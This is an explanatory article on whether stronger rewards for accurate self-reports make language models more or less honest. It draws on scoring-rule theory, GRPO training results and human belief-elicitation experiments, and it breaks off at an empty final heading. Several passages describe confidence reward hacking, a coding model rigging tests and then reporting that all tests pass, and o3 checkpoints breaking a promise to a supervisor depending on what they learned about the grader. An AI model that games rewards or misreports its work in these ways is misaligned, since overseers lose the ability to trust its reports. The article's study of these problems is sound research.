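# Do stronger rewards for accurate self-reports make AI models less honest?

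## What counts as a self-report, and what makes its reward stronger?

A self-report is a statement a language model makes about itself, such as how sure it is of an answer, how good its own work is, or whether it ignored an instruction. Developers increasingly reward models during training for accurate self-reports. Some researchers expect that a stronger reward may improve the reports, while others expect that it may teach the model to change the reports, or the behaviour they describe, in whatever way earns the most reward.

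In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer, such as "80% sure". A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, minus the square of the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). At 80%, a right answer scores 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64. If such answers are right eight times in ten, stating 80% earns 0.64 points on average, while 100% earns 0.60 and 50% earns 0.55, so the model scores highest by stating the true figure. The squared gap is called the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score.

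Adding the Brier term to the reward brought the model's stated confidence closer to its actual success rate. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, a model rewarded only for right answers ended with an average gap of 0.37 between the two. With the Brier term, the gap fell to 0.03 and accuracy hardly changed (62.1%, compared with 63.0% without the term). On six other question sets, the term reduced the gap from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

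### Kinds of self-report

Stated confidence is the easiest self-report to score, but only across many answers, since one wrong answer given with 80% confidence proves little. If a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 answers and gets 600 right, it is overconfident.

A model's grade of its own work can be checked if there is an answer key. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) builds a training set from 385 school-level questions, each paired with a correct and an incorrect answer attributed to the model. A follow-up question asks whether the previous response was true, and the key determines whether "yes" or "no" is correct. An essay or a research plan has no answer key, so someone has to judge both the work and the model's grade.

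Some of a model's accounts of its own conduct are easier to check than others. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a confession as a separate output that the model gives on request after its main answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed and states whether it followed each one. Anyone can check a claim about sentence length by counting the words. It is much harder to establish whether the model failed a test on purpose, because that depends on why it answered as it did.

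Statements of belief are harder to check, because evidence that a belief is false doesn't show whether the model holds it. Reports on moods or character are harder still. *Don't Ask* (2026) separates research on factual self-knowledge, which includes confidence, from research on whether models can report their internal states at all. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with human ratings of their behaviour and found that the two barely matched. On one trait close to helpfulness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of other language models but at only 0.18 with human ratings of the same samples. A developer who used only the model judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly good and rewarded them accordingly.

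### Accuracy, honesty and calibration

A self-report is accurate if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the model represents as true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They call a model inaccurate when its belief is false, and say it lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief in order to get someone to accept that statement. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when it isn't under pressure to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent.

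A self-report can be honest without being accurate, or the reverse. If a model miscounts its words and therefore wrongly reports that it kept to the limit, its report is honest but inaccurate. If a model internally represents its answer as wrong but tells the user it is correct, the report is dishonest, even if the answer happens to be correct and the report is therefore accurate.

A third property, calibration, applies to a whole set of reports. About 70% of the answers that a calibrated model marks at 70% are right. If 60% of a model's answers are right, it could mark every one at 60% and be perfectly calibrated, even if its internal state clearly separates the answers it knows from those it is guessing. Its individual reports would then hide that difference. A model's reports are also sometimes sincere but poorly calibrated, because it represents its answers as near certain and is often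 wrong.

A scoring program compares a report with an outcome and has no access to the belief behind it, so what developers call a reward for honesty is nearly always a reward for accuracy, or for what some judge considers accurate. Gains in accuracy are weak evidence of gains in honesty. Across 27 models that existed by early 2025, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60).

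### Accurate reports and favourable reports

A reward for accurate self-reports is easy to confuse with a reward for favourable ones. Suppose a coding model could not solve a task and rigged the tests instead. It would earn the reward for accuracy by reporting "I rigged the tests", but the reward for a favourable account by reporting "all tests pass". Increasing the reward for favourable accounts would obviously make the model less honest.

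Ordinary training often rewards favourable self-reports, even when no one intends it to. Users and graders like confident, agreeable answers, and OpenAI acknowledges that some training data rewards a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. Its confession method tries to keep that pressure out of the confession by having a separate judge score it only for honesty. Nothing the model admits there changes the reward for its main answer.

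The separation depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge tends to score smooth denials as accurate, the reward trains the model to produce them. The model can also learn to confess to things it did not do if the judge accepts admissions too readily.

### Three meanings of "stronger"

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to apply these rewards. The model produces several responses to each question, and the training program scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and used a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each response with the others for the same question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model trained this way learns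 only from confidence values it wrote. A reward for writing "30%", however large, has no effect if the model never writes it.

**A larger multiplier.** The simplest way to strengthen a reward is to multiply it, say from 1 point to 10. In standard GRPO, this has no effect if training rewards only the report. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's spread, so the multiplier cancels. *ViRA* (2026) proves this for any positive multiplier that applies to every reward in a group, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) derives the same result for training with a single objective. If nine responses in a group of ten tie and one scores lower, the low one gets a normalized score of −3 and the others get one third each, whether the original gap was a whole point or a thousandth. Damani and colleagues, however, left out the division, so the size of the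 reward does affect the update in their training.

**A larger weight relative to other rewards.** Most training rewards several things at once, so changing the weight on one of them can change which response scores highest. Under the formula above, a right answer with a stated confidence of 20% scores 0.36, and a wrong answer at 10% scores −0.01. If the Brier term counts double, they score −0.28 and −0.02, so the wrong answer scores higher. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that a Brier term added to a 1-point reward for correctness is safe only up to a weight of 1. Above that, a model can gain by deliberately answering wrongly with low stated confidence, which they call confidence reward hacking. The low confidence in such a case is accurate and honest, but the reward has distorted the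 answer.

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of models that use tools such as web search, instead tried a weight of one third.

With full weight, a right answer scores at least 0, which it gets when stated with zero confidence, and a wrong answer scores at most 0. With one-third weight, a right answer scores at least two thirds of a point, while a wrong answer still scores at most 0.

The weight a developer sets for a reward may also differ from the weight it has in training. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that when several rewards are added together, the one with the largest scale can dominate the spread that GRPO divides by, and so determine the size of the whole update. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) considers a group of responses that all fail. They all get the same reward for correctness, so only a side reward can distinguish them, and the division scales it up to full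 strength even if it is tiny. If the side reward is for self-reports, it can therefore dominate training on the hardest questions, even at a very small weight.

A developer can also leave the reward formula unchanged and **tell the model that more depends on its report**, for instance that a false one will lead to retraining. This message is text the model reads and adds nothing to any score, so any effect it has depends on what the model has already learned to do with such information.

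### Being shaped by reward and responding to an offer

Experiments that pay people for stating their beliefs resemble the case where a model is told about consequences, because a person hears the offer and weighs it before answering. In reinforcement learning, the model responds first, the response then receives a score, and the update changes which responses are likely next time. This process can work even if the model has no information that a reward exists.

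*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as a selection process that strengthens whatever patterns inside the model led to rewarded behaviour. Quite different patterns can lead to the same behaviour. One model might report 80% confidence because it tracks its own reliability, another because it works out what the grader will reward, and a third because it has learned habits about which numbers to give for which topics. All three could earn the same reward in training and then behave differently once nobody is scoring them.

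Some models do respond to something like an offer of reward. For *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty; the other set reversed the roles. The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The choice of documents made little difference to the early checkpoint, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader.

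So the human evidence is most relevant to models that have learned to reason about their graders, and much less relevant to models whose behavior was shaped by past rewards without such reasoning. Even for the first group, Højmark and colleagues varied what the grader rewarded, so their results don't show whether a larger reward would have changed the models' behavior more.

### Two opposed expectations

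The optimistic view is that a model loses more by lying when the reward for accurate self-reports is larger. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually easier than building an elaborate lie, and that a judge can verify an admission more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault. Even if the judge accepts half of all false denials, honesty still earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts more than half of honest admissions.

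The size of the reward for a convincing report matters when hiding a fault brings some benefit elsewhere. Suppose an admission convinces the judge 90% of the time, a denial does so 50% of the time, and hiding the fault earns 1 point in other rewards. If a convincing report earns 1 point, denial averages 1.5 points in total, compared with 0.9 for admission. If it earns 10 points, admission averages 9 points, compared with 6 for denial.

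People who expect stronger rewards to make models less honest use the same arithmetic but assume a worse judge. If denials convince the judge more often than admissions do, each increase in the reward pushes the model further towards denial. The problem can also arise without a bad judge. Tan and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of which answers are right and still find that putting too much weight on confidence lets a model earn more reward by making deliberate errors. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general point that when a reward signal is flawed, the motives developers intended no longer score highest.

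It also gives a reason not to assume that a model will learn the highest-scoring behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without learning tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Reward can strengthen a distortion only after it appears in the sampled responses.

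## Does a larger reward change which report pays best?

Suppose a model is rewarded only for its stated confidence and can't influence the outcome that decides its score. If it cares only about its average reward, a proper scoring rule makes honest reporting its best choice, and a larger reward doesn't change that. A larger reward can change the best report for a reporter who dislikes risk, and exaggerating often improves the chance of winning when only the top scorer gets a reward. Most of this theory concerns human forecasters, but some common training methods distort reports in similar ways.

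### Why the true probability scores highest

Let p be the probability that an answer is right and q the confidence that the model states. The Brier reward is −(1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The average is

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term is the same whatever the model reports. The term before it is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. At p = 0.8, an honest report still loses 0.16 points on average, because no report can remove the uncertainty in the outcome.

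Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, describe a method that produces every proper rule for yes-or-no events. It starts with any curve g that bends upwards between 0 and 1, and uses the straight line that touches the curve at the reported probability q. The reward is the line's height at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it doesn't. A reporter who believes the probability is p therefore expects a reward equal to the line's height at p. Since the line touches the curve at q and lies below it everywhere else, this expected reward is highest when q = p. The curve g(q) = −q(1 − q) gives the Brier reward. Another curve gives the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the reporter assigned to what happened.

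Many plausible rewards are not proper. *SanSi* (2026) points out that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one trains the answer but not the probability, since the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option. Tan and colleagues note that a published method, which rewards a small absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, isn't proper either. In the simplest version of such a reward, the penalty is the unsquared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome. A model with an 80% chance of being right then loses 0.32 on average if it states 80%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Multiplying this reward by ten increases the benefit of exaggerating from 0.12 to 1.2, so a larger reward makes the problem worse.

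### What a larger multiplier does

If a developer multiplies the Brier reward by w, the expected reward becomes −w(q − p)² − wp(1 − p). The best report is still q = p, and the expected loss from misreporting rises to w(q − p)². The same holds for every proper rule. Armantier and Treich note that a rule stays proper if you multiply it by any positive number or add a constant to each of the two payments, even if the constants differ.

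However, a small error reduces the expected reward very little. A report that is off by 0.1 loses 0.01w on average, and one that is off by 0.05 loses a quarter of that. Someone who can earn up to a dollar per forecast under this rule loses one cent on average by saying 90% when they believe 80%. People may not think very hard to save a cent, so a larger payment could make them more careful even though it doesn't change the best report.

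A model in training doesn't weigh effort in this way, but it learns from noisy scores. If its answers are right 80% of the time, a report of 90% scores 0.03 higher than a report of 80% when the answer is right and 0.17 lower when it is wrong. The overconfident report therefore scores higher four times out of five, but 0.01 lower on average. The difference has a standard deviation of 0.08, so it takes roughly 250 outcomes before the average difference is twice its standard error. Multiplying the reward by ten doesn't reduce that number, because it multiplies the noise by ten as well.

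A developer who wants to discourage one kind of error more than another has to change the shape of the rule. Tan and colleagues define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating something other than its true probability. Under the Brier rule, overstating and understating by the same amount carry the same penalty. One of their alternatives gives a reward of c, the stated confidence, for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At a true probability of 80%, a model that overstates by 0.1 loses 0.039 in expected reward, about twice the 0.019 it loses by understating by 0.1. Both rules are proper, so a model that knew its exact probability would report it under either. Real models make errors, and in the experiments by Tan and colleagues they tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

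### Reporters who dislike risk

So far the reporter has been risk neutral, meaning it cares only about average reward. Most people would give up some expected income to make it more certain. Under the quadratic rule, which is the Brier reward plus 1, a report of 80% earns a reward of 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A report of 56% earns 0.81 or 0.69, respectively. A cautious person may prefer to report 56%, even though this earns less on average when the true probability is 80%.

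Armantier and Treich prove that risk-averse reporters shade their reports towards one half under all the common proper rules, and that more risk-averse reporters shade more. People who enjoy risk report probabilities further from one half than they believe. The effect of larger payments depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person dislikes a gamble over a given percentage of their income. If relative risk aversion rises with income, larger payments move reports further towards one half. If it falls, larger payments move them back towards the person's belief, and if it is constant, the size of the payment makes no difference. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012) also prove this result in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*.

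Armantier and Treich attribute the effect of larger payments on reports to two opposing changes. Larger payments make the reporter richer, and they widen the gap between the good and the bad outcome. The wider gap matters more when relative risk aversion rises with income.

Exponential utility is a convenient example. A payment of x is worth u(x) = −exp(−ax) to the reporter, where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk, and relative risk aversion is ax, which rises with income. At the best report, a small change in q must gain as much utility in one outcome as it loses in the other. Under the quadratic rule, this gives

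logit q = logit p − a(2q − 1),

where logit q is the logarithm of the odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). The term 2q − 1 is the difference between the two payments. When a = 0 the equation reduces to q = p. For a belief of 80%, the best report is about 72% at a = 1. Multiplying all payments by ten has the same effect as multiplying a by ten, and the best report falls to about 56%. If the payments are instead ten times smaller, it rises to 79%.

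The table compares this reporter with three others who also believe the event has an 80% chance. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of the payment adds the same utility, and relative risk aversion is constant. The reporter in the last row needs the first 0.3 points to get by and has logarithmic utility for anything above that, so relative risk aversion falls as payments grow.

| Reporter | Best report at normal payments | Best report at ten times the payments |
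|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 80% | 80% |
| Exponential utility, a = 1 | 72% | 56% |
| Logarithmic utility | 70% | 70% |
| Logarithmic utility above 0.3 points | 65% | 69% |

Switching to another proper rule doesn't solve the problem. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller derive an exact formula for exponential utility and the logarithmic score. The best odds to report are the true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + ab), where a is the reporter's risk aversion and b is the multiplier on the score. For true odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, the best report is 67% when ab = 1 and 53% when ab = 10.

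An experimenter who doesn't know how people value money therefore can't tell whether raising payments will improve their reports. Cutting payments can also make reports worse. When someone has other wealth, their reports approach the truth as payments approach zero, but Armantier and Treich show that the reports can first move further from it. In their experiment, higher payments produced more biased reports.

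### Outside stakes and hedging

A reporter may also gain or lose from the event itself. For example, an employee who forecasts whether a project will succeed may get a bonus if it does. This doesn't change which report is best for a risk-neutral reporter, because the bonus adds a constant to one of the two payments and the rule remains proper. But a risk-averse reporter who gets a bonus if the event happens will report a lower probability. The lower report acts as insurance, because it moves some of the scoring rule's payment to the outcome where the reporter gets no bonus.

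For the exponential reporter with a = 1 and a belief of 80%, a bonus of one point lowers the best report from 72% to 56%, about as large an effect as multiplying the payments by ten. A bonus can also offset an existing distortion. At a belief of 20%, the same reporter would state 28% without a bonus and 21% with a bonus of half a point.

Hedging can make the best report completely independent of the reporter's belief. Armantier and Treich consider a reporter who can also bet on the event, winning k for each unit staked if it happens and losing the stake otherwise. The reporter can then move money between the two outcomes by changing either the report or the bet. If the best bet is neither zero nor the maximum, both must offer the same rate of exchange, which happens only when the report is 1/(1 + k), whatever the reporter's belief p.

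With an even-money bet of up to one point, the exponential reporter with a = 1 reports 50% for every belief between 50% and 88%. The size of the bet still reflects the belief, since someone 80% sure stakes about 0.69 points and someone 60% sure stakes about 0.20. An observer who saw only the reports would wrongly conclude that both were completely uncertain.

### When only the top scorer wins

Risk aversion makes reports too moderate, but competition usually has the opposite effect. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one they believe.

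*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If both report truthfully, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 95% instead raises that to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens. Her expected Brier score gets worse by about 0.02, but only her rank determines whether she wins. She would do this for a small prize as well as a large one, though she gains more from it when the prize is large.

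Real competitors act on this. In 2017, Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, ran a competition to predict college basketball results. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

But a forecaster who is far ahead has the opposite incentive. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) study a forecaster who knows the true probabilities and competes against uninformed rivals who always say 50%. The informed forecaster is more likely to win by moving halfway towards the rivals, for instance from 90% to 70%. This lowers the forecaster's average score but makes a defeat by bad luck less likely. Adding more events doesn't remove this incentive. However, Monroe and colleagues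 also find that two contestants stay roughly truthful if both have a chance of winning and neither knows much about what the other will report.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make the truth strictly better than every other report. They instead award the prize by lottery, giving better forecasters better odds. Truthful reporting stays optimal if each forecaster's odds are based on their score minus the average score of the others, because their own report doesn't affect that average. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores would make truthful reporting no longer optimal, because that sum depends on how the event turns out.

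### Training as a risk-neutral reporter

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximize average reward. Two losses of 0.3 points then count as much as one loss of 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the reports a risk-neutral person would give. An outside stake in the same outcome, such as a point for a right answer, doesn't change the best confidence to report for a given answer. If the algorithm uses the scores as they are, multiplying them by ten makes each update larger but doesn't change its average direction.

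A larger multiplier can even help when developers also penalize the model for drifting from its starting version during training, as many do. Suppose the model initially writes 80% and 90% equally often, the true figure is 80%, and the penalty has a weight of 0.01. With the plain Brier reward, the model that best balances reward against penalty writes 80% about 2.7 times as often as 90%. With ten times the reward, it writes 80% about 22,000 times as often.

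This reasoning fails if something bends the reward before it reaches the model. Three common operations do so.

A wrong report made with 100% confidence gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, so developers usually clip the probability at a small minimum. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaBet* that the clipped score is no longer exactly proper. With a minimum of 1%, a wrong report gets the same penalty at 100% confidence as at 99%. A model that is 98% likely to be right therefore has an average penalty of 0.098 if it reports 98%, but only 0.092 if it reports 100%.

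A larger reward can change which report gets the highest reward if the developer clips the reward itself. Suppose no reward may fall below −1. The plain Brier reward never does, so the limit has no effect. At ten times the size, every wrong answer with a stated confidence above 32% hits the limit. A model that is right 80% of the time then averages −0.52 if it states 80% and −0.20 if it states 100%, so it gets a higher reward by overstating its confidence.

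A developer might set a threshold, giving a model one point whenever the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is at most 0.04. A model with a 70% chance of being right never earns the point by stating 70%, but it earns the point 70% of the time by stating 80% or more. A larger reward only increases the gain from exaggerating.

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each score, which is harmless. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any multiplier shared by all the scores but also changes the relative weight of different outcomes.

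### How normalization produces overconfidence

Suppose a model forecasts an event that happens 80% of the time, and all its reports in a group are close to 80%. If the event happens, the Brier scores in the group barely differ, because the penalty (1 − q)² changes slowly near q = 0.8. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is q², which changes four times as fast, so the scores are four times as spread out. These larger differences should stop the model from raising its reports, but dividing by the spread shrinks them to the same size as the others. Each occurrence of the event then pushes the reports up by as much as each non-occurrence pushes them down. Since the event happens four times out of five, the reports keep rising.

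Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this problem in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and tested it in a simulation. They gave 20 categories of questions random true probabilities and had a minimal model choose among 99 possible reports, from 1% to 99%. Under standard GRPO, the model ended up reporting 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. The average gap between stated and true probabilities was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

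They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap was 0.292 when dividing by the spread and 0.036 without it. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions was nearly equal (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The comparison probably overstates the harm in practice, because the standard GRPO run's score on held-out data began to fall early, and a developer watching that score would have stopped sooner. PPO and RLOO, two other algorithms that don't divide by the spread, also gave well-calibrated reports. So did runs that limited how far each update could move the model, which is different from clipping the reward.

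Bereket and Leskovec trained with a logarithmic reward and examined the Brier reward only by simulating single updates, which showed the same bias. Ye and colleagues have since trained a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air with 106 billion parameters, to search the news and forecast events. They tested both rewards with and without the division. Under each reward, the division made the forecasts steadily worse and too extreme, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before.

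Ye and colleagues also derive a formula for the division's effect in large groups. Training moves reports toward the true probability of each outcome divided by the spread of scores for that outcome, rescaled so that the results add up to 1. In the example above, the ratio becomes 0.8 to 0.05, so the target is 94% instead of 80%. Once the reports have moved to 94%, the spreads differ by a factor of 16 and the target rises to more than 98%. With more than two possible outcomes, the formula also allows other distortions, including reports that give the outcomes too similar probabilities.

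Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with two responses per question, normalization gives the higher-scoring response the same credit regardless of the margin. A report of 90% then beats one of 80% whenever the event happens, and it gains as much from that narrow win as it loses when the event doesn't happen and it scores much lower. The same incentive leads human forecasters to exaggerate in contests.

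These experiments concern forecasts of outside events, where every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. A model's confidence in its own answers fits this pattern only if its responses to a question are all right or all wrong. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the same divisor applies to all of them, so the bias towards certainty should be weaker. Developers can avoid this bias by leaving out the division, as Damani and colleagues did. Reporting the true probability then earns the highest expected reward, whatever the size of the reward.

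## Do larger payments make people state their beliefs more truthfully?

Experiments that pay people for accurate beliefs have produced mixed results. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payment by ten, people's reports moved further from the true odds. In other studies, paying for accuracy made inflation forecasts less extreme and business owners less optimistic. Payment seems to help most when people would otherwise answer carelessly or wishfully, and to do most harm when they already know the answer and the payment rule gives them a reason to hedge.

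### Ten times the payment

Armantier and Treich ran their experiment in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, in 2009, partly because the exchange rate let them offer large sums. The 301 participants, all current or former university students, considered 30 events that depended on a roll of two ten-sided dice, such as rolling a number between 1 and 25. Anyone could in principle calculate each event's true probability, so the researchers could compare it with each participant's report.

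Participants reported each probability indirectly, by choosing one of 149 rows in a table. Each row listed one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't. The payments followed the quadratic rule, so each row corresponded to a stated probability. At the end of a session, the researchers picked one event at random, had a participant roll the dice, and paid everyone according to the row they had chosen for that event.

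The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9 at the time. A second group could earn ten times as much, slightly more than a university graduate's monthly starting salary. A third group saw the tenfold payments but knew they were hypothetical, and each member received a flat fee of 3,000 francs.

Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports and estimated its slope where it crosses the line of truthful reports. A slope of 1 means reports change by as much as the odds do, while a slope near 0 means people give almost the same report whatever the odds. The table covers the ten simplest events, and the typical reports come from the fitted curves.

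| | Control | Ten times the payment | Hypothetical payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Typical report for an 80% event | 74% | 61% | 78% |
| Typical report for a 5% event | 13% | 35% | 7% |
| Neighbouring events ranked in the wrong order, per person | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Higher pay therefore made reports much more biased. Two of the ten events had a 3% and a 5% chance of happening, so a truthful person would have given two reports below 7%. Among the 43 people in the high-pay group, only one report on these events was below 7% or above 93%. Without real payments, reports were less biased but noisier. People more often rated the less likely of two events as more likely, and the random error in their reports had a standard deviation of 0.133, compared with 0.107 in the control group.

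Armantier and Treich conclude that their participants' relative risk aversion rose with income. When it does, theory predicts that larger payments push reports towards one half. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (updated in 2026), list the published version of the experiment among those in which incentives made reports worse. Healy also suggests risk aversion as a possible reason.

Risk aversion can't be the whole explanation, because people gave different reports for events with the same odds. In another set of ten events, participants worked out the chance that the sum of the two dice fell within a given range. The slope dropped to 0.49 in the control group, 0.24 with tenfold pay and 0.71 with hypothetical pay. People apparently also shift their reports towards the middle when they find the odds hard to calculate. Tenfold pay slightly reduced the number of ranking mistakes on these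 harder events, from 1.7 to 1.5 per person, but it again made the bias worse.

Armantier and Treich also gave some participants an outside stake in the event, a bonus paid whenever it happened. For an event with an 80% chance, the typical report fell from 74% without a bonus to 69% with a bonus of 2,000 francs and 64% with one of 8,000 francs. Theory predicts a stronger effect, with the larger bonus leading people to understate the odds of every event, but participants still overstated the odds of unlikely ones.

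Two other groups could bet up to 2,000 francs on each event. They tended to bet more on likely events and to state lower probabilities for those events than the control group did, as if using the scoring rule to insure their bets.

### Knowing how the payment works

Economists have tried to solve the problem of risk aversion by rewarding people with chances to win a prize. Under the binarized scoring rule, someone who states a probability of q wins a fixed prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. Because the prize is always the same size, anyone who wants the best chance of winning should report their true belief, however much they dislike risk.

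*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested this rule on students at the University of Pittsburgh. Participants learned the chance that the computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, for instance 8 in 10. They then stated how likely it was that the selected urn was red. The correct answer was the number they had just read, so the researchers counted any other answer as a false report.

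The prize was $8. The first three columns of the table show part of the payoff schedule, and the last shows the overall chance of winning when the red urn has an 80% chance.

| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
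| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, which is worth eight cents. But it raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. Someone who looks at the two middle columns without combining them could easily prefer the false report.

Danz and colleagues told every group that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but varied what else each group learned. One group received full details of the procedure, including the two chances of winning attached to any report its members considered. A second received the same details and a calculator that combined the two chances. A third saw no figures, and a fourth read a short description of the procedure without figures. A fifth began without figures, but its members learned after each round what chance of winning their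 reports had earned.

| Group | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% | Towards 50% | Towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full details and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Short description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
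| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.1% | 40.5% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

The last two columns break down the false reports counted in the column before them. The few false reports that fall in neither column were on the wrong side of 50%.

People who knew the details of the rule made about twice as many false reports as people who saw no figures. In the group with full details, false reports missed the true chance by 17 percentage points on average, and 85% of participants gave at least one false report in ten rounds. One participant explained that a report of 50% gave a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had selected.

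The calculator removed the pull towards 50%, but many people still gave false reports. Danz and colleagues estimate that about 38% of the full-details group's false reports on chances other than 50% would have occurred without any figures. They attribute roughly another 25% to difficulty combining the two chances and the remaining 37% to other features of the rule, such as the opportunity to hedge. Risk aversion, measured by a separate set of choices, didn't predict who gave false reports.

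In the feedback group, false reports became more common as people learned about the rule, but most of the false reports in the last two rounds moved away from 50%. These results support the claim that learning about the rule leads to more false reports, but not Danz and colleagues' interpretation that the increase shows a growing bias towards the centre.

All of these groups could win the same $8, so the experiment varied people's knowledge of the payment rule, not its size. It doesn't show that a larger prize would have made the reports worse, or that unpaid people would have reported better. People in the group without figures were also working for the prize, and they knew that accuracy would help them win.

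Danz and colleagues use these results to argue for a standard they call behavioural incentive compatibility. A rule is incentive compatible in the usual sense if telling the truth is the best choice in theory. Their standard also requires that people treat it as the best choice in practice. They propose two minimum conditions: telling people the details of the payments should make truthful reports more common, and most people who choose directly among the payments should pick the one that is best in theory.

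The binarized rule also fails the second condition. Without mentioning beliefs, Danz and colleagues asked 162 people to choose among 11 pairs of winning chances like those in the table, and told them how likely each half of the pair was to count. When the "red" half had a 20% chance of counting, 51% chose a pair closer to the middle than the best one, and 20% chose a more extreme pair. When the chance was 30%, the figures were 38% and 19%.

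The quadratic rule, which pays money directly, also failed the first condition. In an online version of the urn task, 39.2% of reports were false when people knew the details and 25.6% when they didn't. A later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), concludes that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

One of their experiments comes close to the self-reports that developers want from language models. Students solved addition problems and then stated how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. When students weren't given the figures behind the binarized rule, men's stated chance of ranking first was 15 percentage points higher than that of women who had performed equally well. When students were given them, the gap was only 4 points and no longer statistically significant, mainly because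 men's reports moved towards the middle. The students' real beliefs are unknown, but the larger gap agrees with an earlier study that simply paid people a dollar for guessing their rank.

There is little new evidence on whether the main result replicates. In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original laboratory data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes a mistake in the original analysis less likely, but it adds no new participants. In *Replication*, Lehmann (2025) registered a new experiment in which people would predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference but recruited 8, and the registry entry reports no results.

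### Where payment improves the answers

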